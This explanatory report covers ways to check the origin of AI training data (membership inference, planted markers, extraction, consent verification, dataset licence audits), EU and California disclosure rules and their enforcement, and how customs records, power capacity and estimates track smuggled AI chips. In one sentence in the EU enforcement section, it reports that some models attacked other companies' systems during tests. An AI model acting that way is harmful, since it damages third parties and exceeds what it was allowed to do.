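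The best of 18 methods scored 0.68, meaning that if given one training text and one unseen text, it would rank them correctly 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores improved with model size up to 13 billion weights, but were no better at 32 billion. Collections of mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other material. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the training and unseen texts, scores shifted by up to 0.42, more than twice the best method's advantage over guessing. A plaintiff who chose the wrong comparison texts could therefore get a misleadingly high or low score for reasons unrelated to training.

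### Planting a marker before publication

An owner who plans ahead can avoid the comparison problem. Before publishing a page, it draws up a list of random, meaningless strings, picks one by lot and hides it in the page. Later it measures a model's loss on every string in the list. If the model never trained on the published string, that string is no more likely than any other to have a low loss. For a list of N strings, Zhang and colleagues show that

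chance that the published string ranks among the k lowest by luck ≤ k ÷ N

With 1,000 strings, counting a published string among the 10 lowest as a positive result gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The owner doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model.

The string must be random and must not influence anything else on the web, so it should be something no human reader would quote. The owner also has to disclose every marker it planted. If it plants 100 and reports only the most successful, there is a 63% chance that at least one ranks in the lowest 1% by luck. Depositing the full list with a third party before publication would let a court check that the owner reported every marker.

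Developers usually clean their data, and a string of random characters is easy to remove. A watermark is harder to spot because it only slightly changes how often certain words appear. According to Zhang and colleagues, it can leave a detectable trace in a model even if only 5% of the training text carries it. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) uses marked rephrasings for the same purpose. In its experiments, each planted test set made up less than 0.001% of a training corpus, and a model trained without them was used to check for false alarms.

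Some marker tests also need access that an outsider may lack. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model assigns to planted markers and to matched controls, which a company that offers only a chat window may not reveal. Markers can't help with works published before the owner began planting them, which include most existing books and speech datasets. Even a clear result does not show how the text reached the developer. It might have come from the owner's website, a pirate copy or an aggregator that claimed to have a licence.

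### Passages that a model can reproduce

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce text from its training data. It can be strong evidence that a passage was in that data if the prompt is short and the passage is long and unusual. Zhang and colleagues estimate the chance of a false positive as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. The prompt "1 2 3 4" has essentially one plausible continuation, so a model that answers "5 6 7 8" hasn't been shown to have trained on that text. A particular paragraph of a news report is one of so many plausible continuations that a model is very unlikely to produce it by accident.

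Some exact matches are weak evidence that a model was trained on a particular source. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples such as a numbered list of American presidents with their terms of office. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that the passages one OLMo model had memorised were often software licences and other boilerplate, which appear in too many files to identify a source. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) suggests that some models learned famous passages from quotations elsewhere, without training on the whole book.

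A failed extraction is even harder to interpret, and a developer can't use one to show that it left a book out. The same paper found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books almost entirely, but the amount varied widely between books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of its experiments on commercial models recovered 10% of a book or less. Larger models tend to reproduce more, but *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that every size of Llama 2 it tested had barely memorised Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*, though they had memorised much more of *The Great Gatsby*.

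### A perfect record of a forged consent form

Suppose a vendor sells recordings of 10,000 speakers and has forged consent forms for 1,000 of them. It hashes the recordings and forms, and the developer commits to those hashes, trains on the files and produces a proof. The proof is correct because the developer used exactly those files. It does not reveal the forgeries, since a forged form has a valid hash just as a genuine one does. The fine-tuning system that Akgül and colleagues designed binds the data's sources and licences to the training proof, but it would also bind an invented licence. Vandendriessche and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a malicious dataset in a valid format would pass their platform's checks.

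A commitment can still limit when someone can forge a document. If the vendor has to publish the hashes on the day of collection, it can't invent missing forms after a speaker complains. It would have to forge them in advance, without knowing which speakers might later object. Publishing the hashes takes almost no money or effort and would prevent some of the easiest frauds.

Signing data at the moment of capture puts the first reliable record closer to the data's origin. Under the open standard C2PA, which several camera makers have adopted, a camera signs each photograph along with details such as the time and place. A tamper-resistant chip can hold the signing key, and if nobody has extracted the key, the signature is good evidence that a particular camera took the photograph. It does not show that the person in the photograph agreed to anything, and a camera will also sign a photograph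 of a screen.

Most datasets contain edited files, and cropping or resizing an image breaks the camera's signature. Editing software can add its own signature, but the buyer then has to trust that software. A zero-knowledge proof can show that an edit was permitted without revealing the original. Balan and colleagues describe an early system that took about five minutes to produce a proof for a 128-by-128-pixel image, and a newer one that proves redactions of very large images in under a second. Speech datasets are further behind because microphones that sign their recordings were not yet on sale in 2025.

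Creators can also use C2PA records to state whether they allow AI training. A dishonest collector can remove the record, but it could be recovered from a registry that matches images by their content. For recordings of people, the contributor could sign the consent with a digital identity issued by an independent body. To forge consent, the vendor would then need stolen, rented or invented identities. That is harder than forging a handwritten signature, but data workers already rent each other's platform accounts and might rent these identities too.

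The most direct check is to ask the contributors. In the example, 10% of the speakers never consented. If a checker picks 60 speakers at random and reaches half of those whose forms are forged, the chance of finding at least one forgery is about 95%. A single denial could be a lapse of memory, so a cautious buyer might try to contact 200 speakers, which should produce about ten denials. These figures are calculated, not taken from a trial, and they assume that people answer truthfully. Some contributors might falsely confirm their consent to keep their work, or falsely deny it in the hope of more money.

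The speakers' phone numbers should come from a source other than the vendor, such as a mobile-money company's payment records. Or an outside body could collect contact details at the time of recording and withhold them from the buyer to protect the speakers' privacy. The checker should also count the speakers it can't reach. Some real speakers will have moved or changed their numbers, but if the vendor invented some of the speakers, an unusually large share will never answer.

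The checker should ask speakers what they recorded, what the collector said the recording was for and how much the collector paid, as well as whether they signed. A speaker who signed may have been told that the recording was for a voice assistant, or may have been offered an inducement like the one that led the Kenyan court to reject the consent World had obtained. For text copied from the web, there may be no contributor to call. A checker can contact the website's owner and look up archived copies of the site's terms of use, but the owner may have copied the text from someone else.

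## Surveys of datasets and public disclosures

Researchers can test a single dataset by phoning speakers. To learn how often records of origin are missing or wrong across the industry, they have to check hundreds of datasets or many companies at once, and at that scale they mostly compare documents with each other.

### Tracing licences back to the creator

Developers often download datasets from hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where the listed licence is whatever the uploader entered. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) describes an audit of 44 collections containing 1,858 text datasets, which experts chose because developers widely use them to fine-tune models. Annotators with legal and AI expertise traced each dataset to its creators and recorded the licence the creators had chosen.

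Hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and the error rate was above 50%. After the annotators traced the datasets, only about 30% still had no known licence, so more than half of the missing licences existed but had not been carried over from the creator to the hosting site. The creator's licence was often stricter than the one on the site, so a company that trusted the site could unknowingly break the creator's terms.

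Those figures describe the datasets of 2023. In December 2024 the initiative published a larger audit of almost 4,000 text, speech and video datasets, covering 608 languages and organisations in 67 countries. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content in widely used ones had non-commercial restrictions. Someone who compiles a dataset can therefore offer it on more generous terms than the original authors agreed to. The audit also found that relative coverage of languages and regions had not improved significantly since 2013. Its country figures are based on the location of the organisations that built the datasets, so Swahili recordings compiled by an American university would count as American.

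This method can expose a false licence only if the creator's own page contradicts it. If the creator had no right to the material, the auditors would still record the invalid licence.

A more recent audit, *ES-Trace* (2026), examined 77 documents related to 26 code-writing models. It found little information about labour, and some of the evidence was about a different model or version from the one it was meant to describe. Someone reading only one document would have had no reason to suspect the mismatch.

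### Voluntary standards

Researchers have proposed standard forms for recording origin when a dataset is made. A "datasheet" describes a dataset, and a "model card" does the same for a model. Hugging Face provides templates for both, but many developers don't use them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a survey led by Weixin Liang, which found that only 44.2% of models on the site had a card. Developers who did write one often skipped the sections on limitations and evaluation.

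Companies have also written standards for trading data with each other. In 2024 the Data & Trust Alliance, whose members include IBM and Mastercard, published a standard set of fields for recording a dataset's source, history and permitted uses. Outsiders can't easily count how many datasets have such a record, because sellers pass it to buyers privately. The closest thing to a public register is the Data Provenance Explorer, a free tool that lets users search the datasets audited by the Data Provenance Initiative and generates a "provenance card" for them. It covers public datasets, but labelling vendors mostly sell private ones.

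### What the EU summary must contain

The EU AI Act requires any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training data, even if it gives the model away. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form, which requires much more detail for some kinds of data than for others.

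| Kind of data | What the developer must publish | What it need not publish |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones | Names of smaller ones |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it used any, and the type (text, audio and so on) | The licensor and the terms |
| Other private data, such as a broker's | A general description; names only if already publicly known | Names of other datasets and of the broker |
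| Scraped web pages | Crawler names, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Other domains; individual works |
| User data | The services it came from | Individual users |
| AI-generated data | Names of the models used, if they are on the market | The individual outputs |
| Labelling by people the developer commissioned | A narrative description | The vendor, the country and the pay |

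A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. A developer that trains on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text must therefore name only the datasets above 300 billion tokens. Books3, the pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, would come to about 20 billion tokens at 100,000 tokens a book, so the developer could download it separately and train on it without naming it.

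Private data is even harder to trace. If a developer bought Somali telephone calls from a broker, it could describe them as "audio, personal data, Somali". No field requires the country of collection or any evidence of consent. The developer must mention regional characteristics only if the information is readily available and relevant, and these characteristics describe the data's content rather than where it was collected.

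The Commission allows this to protect trade secrets. It argues that licensed data needs little disclosure because the rightsholders are parties to the contract and already know about it. This reasoning applies to a newspaper that signed a deal with a developer, but not to a person whose recording a vendor has resold. The template requires even less detail about data bought from such vendors than about scraped websites.

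The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may check whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data.

### Five summaries and six missing developers

The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the AI Office could not enforce it for another year. Models already on the market have until August 2027. In a study accepted at the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked at what companies had published by January 2026.

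They divided the template into 242 small checks, such as whether the company gives its name and, separately, its contact details. They scored each check 1 for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a poor or missing one, then weighted the scores by the importance of each check and averaged them into two percentages. "Transparency" covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while "usefulness" covers how easily people can find and understand the information.

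An initial search found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Four summaries from smaller developers did turn up, along with a similar document from Microsoft.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
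| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft did not label its document as an EU summary, so it may not have intended to meet the template. Where the template covers the use of public data, the document instead states that Microsoft obeys personal information laws.

One researcher scored each summary and a second checked the scores, so their complete agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement between two independent scorers would be. But the gap between Phi-4 and the others is too large for this to matter much.

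A disclosure can also score high without showing much about where the data came from. Bria says it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little information, and its section on private sources scored 100%. The section would have scored the same if Bria's statement were false, because the researchers had only the document, not the training data.

The leading developers were still absent in March 2026, when the same researchers published *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. They suspected that companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the rules required. This is a poor excuse for a large company, since small open-source teams had filled in the form.

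Many developers have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, but signing is a poor indicator of openness about data. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 39 models and found that those from signatories scored slightly higher overall (27.6 against 26.3), almost entirely because of documents about how customers may use the models. Models from non-signatories scored higher on training data.

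### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. If so, the total number of companies without a summary a year after the duty to publish began was probably higher, since some of those in talks may not have published one either.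 But Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission gave the figure of 30 for all its requests, including those about safety.

The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, later confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The inclusion of OpenAI and Anthropic does not show that either lacked a summary, because the Commission was also asking about models that had attacked other companies' systems during tests.

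By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that a request does not by itself imply a breach or a penalty. But the requests put more pressure on companies than the original duty did, because a company that ignores one or gives a misleading answer risks the same maximum fine. In serious cases the Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU.

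### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required a "high-level summary" of the training data for generative AI systems released to the public since January 2022. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists 12 required items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain personal information, and when the data was collected. Disclosing sources or owners could reveal a vendor or broker that the EU form would leave unnamed, but the law does not define how much detail is enough.

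OpenAI's disclosure shows how little a developer may choose to reveal. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, says it lists publicly available internet sources, licensed third-party datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. These categories would fit almost any large developer. They would not help an illustrator find out whether the company had trained on a particular drawing, or a data worker identify the client behind a task.

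The law also has no enforcement provision of its own. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, the state's attorney general can choose whether to enforce it and would have to do so under a general law on unfair competition.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued to block the law. On 5 March Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend enforcement against it, finding its claims about trade secrets too general. The judge accepted that a training dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had not shown what was special about its own. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later, Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported.

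### What companies tell the transparency index

Unlike either law, the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers where companies' data workers are. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 questions, with two people scoring each answer independently. Twelve of the questions are about how the company acquired its data. They cover the five largest sources of licensed data and of new human-made data, the instructions to workers, and the workers' pay, location and legal protections.

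The average score on these 12 questions was 31%. IBM answered all of them and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, answered 11, but OpenAI answered only one. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI answered none. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data.

A company may earn a full score without naming a vendor, since it generally gets the point if it makes clear that a contract forbids disclosure. The limit of five sources may also leave vendors out, since SOMO's map of vendors suggested that Amazon used 18.

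The average score for all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of that drop is probably due to changes in the index, because 55 of the questions were new and the researchers had made several others stricter. Companies were also less willing to take part. Fourteen submitted reports in 2024 but only seven did in 2025, so the researchers compiled the other six reports from public documents.

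### Can a disclosure expose a lie?

A false entry is harder to spot than an empty field because it looks like a true one until somebody compares it with another record. In 2024, for example, several companies reported to the index that they had used no human labour to create their training data. They received credit for clarity, but readers had no list of workers or payments to check the answer against.

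The licence audits found misstatements because the creators' own pages were public. For scraped data, a website's owner can check a developer's summary against its server logs, which show when a crawler visited and the name it used. If the summary leaves out that crawler or gives dates earlier than the logged visits, the owner has grounds for a complaint. The logs are not conclusive, because the developer may have collected the pages without training on them.

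A similar comparison is possible for AI-generated data. A laboratory that distilled Claude to train a model for the EU market would have to name Claude in its summary, and Anthropic could compare the summary with its logs. But if the laboratory bought saved conversations from a data vendor, as SenseTime allegedly did, it could probably report them as private data and describe them only in general terms.

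Outsiders can sometimes check a disclosure against the dataset itself. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, point out that the public learned of the child abuse images in the LAION-5B dataset only because outside researchers could inspect it. No summary would have revealed the images, since the dataset's compilers did not intend to include them. When the data is private, outsiders have to rely on a technical proof of what the developer trained on or on an insider's account. The Commission has launched a tool for whistleblowers to report suspected breaches of the AI Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

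Even a vague disclosure law can be useful, because it makes developers publish statements that someone may later prove false. A developer that publishes "licensed data only" and then loses a copyright case also faces trouble with the regulator. This works best when the statement is specific. OpenAI's list of categories is so general that it would be hard to contradict, whatever a court discovered.

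### Why developers keep their sources secret

Developers usually cite competition as a reason not to disclose their data sources. xAI argued that companies spend significant time and money finding good data and that the California law would "gut the AI industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). The argument has some merit, since a rival that knew which sources a company had selected could copy the choice without paying for the experiments behind it. It is weaker when applied to disclosing a vendor's name or the country where the vendor recorded speech, which would reveal much less about how to build a model. xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak.

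Lawsuits are probably at least as important. Wan et al. and Orr both say that copyright litigation gives developers a reason to disclose less, and Anthropic settled a lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would exceed that only for a company with revenue above $50 billion. A smaller developer hiding a similar liability could rationally prefer the fine to disclosure, unless it feared losing access to the EU market.

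These pressures affect every developer, yet IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the index while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues conclude that much of the difference is a matter of choice. IBM may also have less to lose from disclosure and more to gain. It sells mainly to businesses, which may want assurances about a model's data, and it put the total cost of one of its Granite models at only $10 million. Its example shows that full disclosure is feasible for a commercial developer, but disclosure could do more harm to a company whose main product is the most capable model on the market.

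## Trade statistics and power capacity as a check on declared destinations

An investigator can check a buyer's declaration against records that customs offices and electricity companies keep for their own purposes, without entering the buyer's premises. This may show that a declared destination is implausible, but it rarely shows where the goods went instead.

### Comparing two countries' customs records

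When goods cross a border, one country records an export and the other records an import. Mirror statistics compare the two records. Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, used them to study how importers in China avoided tax on goods from Hong Kong. For each of 1,663 products traded in 1998, they calculated

gap = log(exports reported by Hong Kong) − log(imports reported by China)

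The gap is 0.22 if Hong Kong reported $10 million and China reported $8 million, and zero if the figures match. Fisman and Wei found that the gap grew by about 3% for each extra percentage point of Chinese tax on a product.

Much of the missing trade had entered China labelled as other products. The gap was larger when similar products carried a lower tax, and once Fisman and Wei allowed for this relabelling, they found no shortfall in total quantities. In 1996, for example, the average gap was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed types of furniture than for the least taxed. After China made its furniture taxes uniform in 1997, the difference fell to about 3%.

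The size of a gap between reported exports and imports means little by itself. Hong Kong re-exported more than five times as many goods as it exported of its own, and Chinese customs sometimes recorded the re-exports as Hong Kong's own goods. As a result, the average gap was negative, with China reporting more than Hong Kong had apparently sent. Fisman and Wei could still detect evasion because these recording errors should affect high-tax and low-tax products alike. They also found that the tax rate made no difference to the gap for products that China had fully exempted from tariffs, as one would expect if tax was the motive.

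The method is harder to apply to AI chips. An export ban has no rate that varies from product to product, and customs codes put AI servers in the same categories as many ordinary computers. Mirror statistics also work only if one side reports honestly. If a smuggler takes servers from Malaysia to China without declaring them in either country, neither country records the trade and the gap is zero. In the Houston case, the two countries' records would have matched if a Chinese importer had also called the chips "adapters".

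### Goods that pass through a third country

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States restricted sales of many ordinary chips to Russia as well as advanced ones. The usual way around this is to export the goods to a country such as Turkey or the United Arab Emirates and then send them on to Russia, as the lawyer David Rybicki explains in Gerut (2026), *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. American and Turkish records of the shipment to Turkey can match, because the goods do arrive there. Russian records are little help in tracing the onward shipment, because Russia stopped publishing detailed customs figures in 2022.

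An analyst can instead look for a third country that suddenly imports far more than it needs. Suppose its imports of a restricted component rise from $10 million to $60 million a year, while its imports of similar, unrestricted components rise by half. Ordinary growth would explain $15 million of the new total, leaving $45 million unexplained. A new electronics factory could account for that, so the analyst would also have to check what the country makes.

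Restricted goods almost certainly reach Russia in large quantities. Gerut cites a 2024 report by US Senate investigators that put Russia's imports of materials for military production at $8.8 billion between January and October 2023. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, and 72% of them came from the United States. But a component taken from a missile does not show which country it passed through, and Russia may have bought some of the components before the restrictions.

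Records of individual shipments are more useful than national totals because they can show which companies and chips were involved. The American nonprofit C4ADS examined shipments between 2022 and 2025 and found $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Some went from Taiwan to Vietnam and then to Hong Kong. Vietnam has chip-testing plants, so a shipment there can look legitimate. One Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million worth in one day in March 2025. Some records of valuable shipments left out weight and freight cost, and gave suspiciously round import values.

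C4ADS counted only shipments whose records explicitly named the chips. The $13.4 million it counted is about 0.5% of what Company-1 allegedly spent on Super Micro servers, so this kind of search probably misses most of the trade. It is more useful for finding companies to investigate than for measuring the trade.

Investigators can also use shipping records to check what a seller says about its own conduct. Nvidia says that by the summer of 2025 it had put on a block list Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company now under criminal investigation in the United States. But more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips reached Megaspeed over the next eight months, according to shipping records described in The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. Megaspeed denies helping anyone get around export controls.

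### Singapore: a false alarm

People usually quote Singapore's share of Nvidia's chip sales as 22%, a little higher than in Nvidia's February 2025 filing, but Kok and Latiff reported in *Nvidia fallout throws spotlight on Southeast Asia's AI boom* that only 1% physically arrived there. The sales figures once seemed to show a huge diversion through Singapore, because anyone who mistook the 22% for exports to Singapore would conclude that about 95% of those chips had gone missing.

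Most of the chips that companies in Singapore paid for had gone straight to other countries. Customs records would not have caused the same alarm, because exporters must declare where goods are going as well as who is paying.

This explains the total, but it does not show that every sale within it was legitimate. Singapore has charged five people in its server fraud case. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that the government knows exactly how data centres in Singapore use their chips, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. But that does not cover a server that a Singaporean company buys and sends to Malaysia.

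### Can the buyer power its servers?

AI servers need so much electricity that an outsider can often tell whether a buyer could run what it has ordered. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at Company-1's storage site. An eight-chip server draws roughly 10 to 14 kW at full load, depending on the generation, so that many real ones would need

2,107 × 10 kW ≈ 21 MW to 2,107 × 14 kW ≈ 30 MW

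before cooling. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* implies a higher figure for some newer equipment. It puts a rack of 72 Nvidia chips at about a quarter of 600 kW, or 2.1 kW per chip, and at that rate the same number of chips would need 35 MW. The estimate is rough, but it is precise enough to rule out a 5 MW building.

News reports identify Company-1 as OBON, a Thai company behind the cloud provider Siam AI. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers contained about 80,000 chips. These would need 100 to 140 MW in eight-chip servers. *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that US officials reached a similar figure and concluded that OBON lacked the roughly 100 MW of data-centre space its servers required. The indictment likewise alleges that Company-1 could neither store nor use everything it bought.

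OBON's public plans were much smaller. In May 2024, OneAsia and OBON announced several "4K" computing clusters at OneAsia's data centre in northern Bangkok, an investment of more than $300 million. The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) calls the building small. If "4K" means about 4,000 chips, a salesperson could have calculated from a press release that OBON would need 20 such clusters to use 80,000 chips.

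According to Dent, Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan is not a red flag. This is partly right, because cloud companies have to order chips before their buildings are ready, and a rule against selling to anyone without spare power would shut out most new firms. But the US guidance of May 2025 treats it as a red flag when a data centre can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for its order. A growth plan may answer that concern, and the seller can ask for evidence, such as a construction contract or the electricity company's confirmation of a grid connection date. If the buyer misses the planned dates but keeps ordering, the explanation becomes less convincing.

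The Business Times reports that in the spring of 2025, four Nvidia executives told Gregory Allen, then a think-tank researcher, that the company prevented smuggling partly by making sure customers had enough power to run their chips. Such a check is more reliable when the information comes from the electricity company rather than the buyer.

National figures are a poor substitute for information about a particular buyer. Officials told reporters that Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres, so OBON's servers would have taken up a large share of that capacity. But Kok and Latiff give a total of 3,400 MW for 42 Thai data centres, of which 100 MW would be only 3%. That total covers data centres of all kinds and probably includes some unfinished ones, since it averages 81 MW per centre.

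Power use that seems to match an order doesn't prove that all the servers are there, either. If a buyer ordered 2,107 of the newer servers and sold a quarter of them, the rest would draw about 22 MW, which would look normal for the full order to an investigator who assumed they were the older kind. Servers still in boxes draw no power, so a low electricity bill might only mean that installation is late. The check works best when a buyer orders many times more servers than its capacity can power, as OBON allegedly did.

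The power-capacity check also works only for goods that use a lot of electricity in one place, so it is no use for tracing the cheap microcontrollers that turn up in Russian missiles.

### How many chips have reached China?

Three groups have estimated how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. To compare different chips, two of the groups convert them to "H100-equivalents", a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100.

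| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 140,000 (20,000 to 800,000) | Builds on the CNAS figure | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| Chips in 2025 | Not covered | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| H100-equivalents to the end of 2025 | Not covered | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

(Brackets give 90% ranges.)

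Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the first estimate for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. They multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold. Reporters had found dozens of sellers, but each might have sold from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, so the estimate's range is wide. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk then projected the CNAS figure into 2025.

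Epoch AI combined two methods. The first follows CNAS in estimating sales inside China, adds chips that buyers import without a dealer, and gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The second starts with alleged diversions in court papers and news reports, lowers the total for claims that may be false or exaggerated, then raises it for undiscovered cases, which gives about 530,000. The adjustment for undiscovered cases affects this estimate most. If a quarter of diverted chips are discovered, the known total has to be multiplied by four, but if only 10% are, it has to be multiplied by ten.

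The three estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since both later ones draw on CNAS's work. Two cases that no court has decided, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions.

The Institute for Progress, another American think tank, uses a figure of 276,000 smuggled chips for 2026, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). It reached this number by assuming that smugglers would take 4% of the chips American companies planned to make. The figure may be reasonable for planning, but it isn't new evidence about smuggling.

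### How much computing power does China rent abroad?

None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia. ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress estimates rented computing in 2026 at about 1 million of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents available to China (22%), and expects 2.8 million of 8.8 million (32%) by the end of 2027. Singh gives similar shares, a quarter and a third, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

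ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China rented about a fifth of its computing power as of November 2026. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the share was a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. In April, ChinaTalk estimated the overall share at more than a third. The drop came with a new model of China's total supply and doesn't mean Chinese companies were renting less. Sites in Malaysia and Indonesia with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October.

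The total is itself very uncertain. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one analyst added up the chips that China had bought, smuggled, made and rented, while another estimated how much computing its AI models would need. They compared results only after finishing, and both got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Their agreement is more reassuring than the agreement between the smuggling estimates because their methods were so different, but ChinaTalk still considers it very unlikely that the figure is accurate to much better than a factor of ten.

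Analysts can detect a large data centre from outside more easily than they can identify who uses it. About 94% of the capacity that Epoch AI tracks at overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia. DayOne runs the two largest and gets 69% of its revenue from an unnamed technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks the customer is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The inference is sensible, but the revenue share doesn't show how many AI chips ByteDance uses at these sites.

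Some of Megaspeed's chips could count as either diverted or rented. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. The other 50,000 may be in China, or they may be serving a Chinese customer from a Malaysian building that Nvidia didn't visit. If they are in Malaysia, they are rented, and almost 40% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions should not be there.

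## Traceability schemes for minerals, timber and factories: the long-run record

Certification schemes tried to prove the origin of minerals, timber and clothing from weakly governed places long before anyone tried to trace AI chips. One such scheme covers tantalum, a metal used in AI hardware for capacitors, which store electric charge on circuit boards. Its main ore, coltan, comes largely from the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, which supplied an estimated 44% of the world's tantalum in 2019. The Global Witness press release *Conflict Coltan, AI Demand and the Risk of Runaway Harm* (allAfrica, 2026) warns that demand from data centres could worsen the harm the trade already does.

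The mines at Rubaya, in eastern Congo, produce about 15% of the world's coltan. M23, an armed group that Rwanda backs, has controlled them since April 2024. The UN estimates that M23 earns about $800,000 a month by taxing coltan. A company that doesn't want to fund M23 needs to know which mine its tantalum came from, but it can't tell that from a finished capacitor.

### How a bag gets its tag

Many buyers rely on the International Tin Supply Chain Initiative (ITSCI), which the tin industry's trade association set up in 2009 and the tantalum industry's association later joined. Global Witness' *The ITSCI Laundromat* (2022) describes how it works in Congo:

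1. Inspectors visit a mine and approve it if they find no armed groups, and no young children or pregnant women at work.
2. At an approved mine, a government agent seals each bag of ore with a numbered tag and writes the number, weight and mine in a logbook.
3. A trader may open the bag to process the ore. A second government office then seals it with a new tag.
4. An exporter buys the bag and ships it to a smelter, which extracts the metal.

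ITSCI's partner Pact, an American non-profit, supplies the tags and records any problems it finds.

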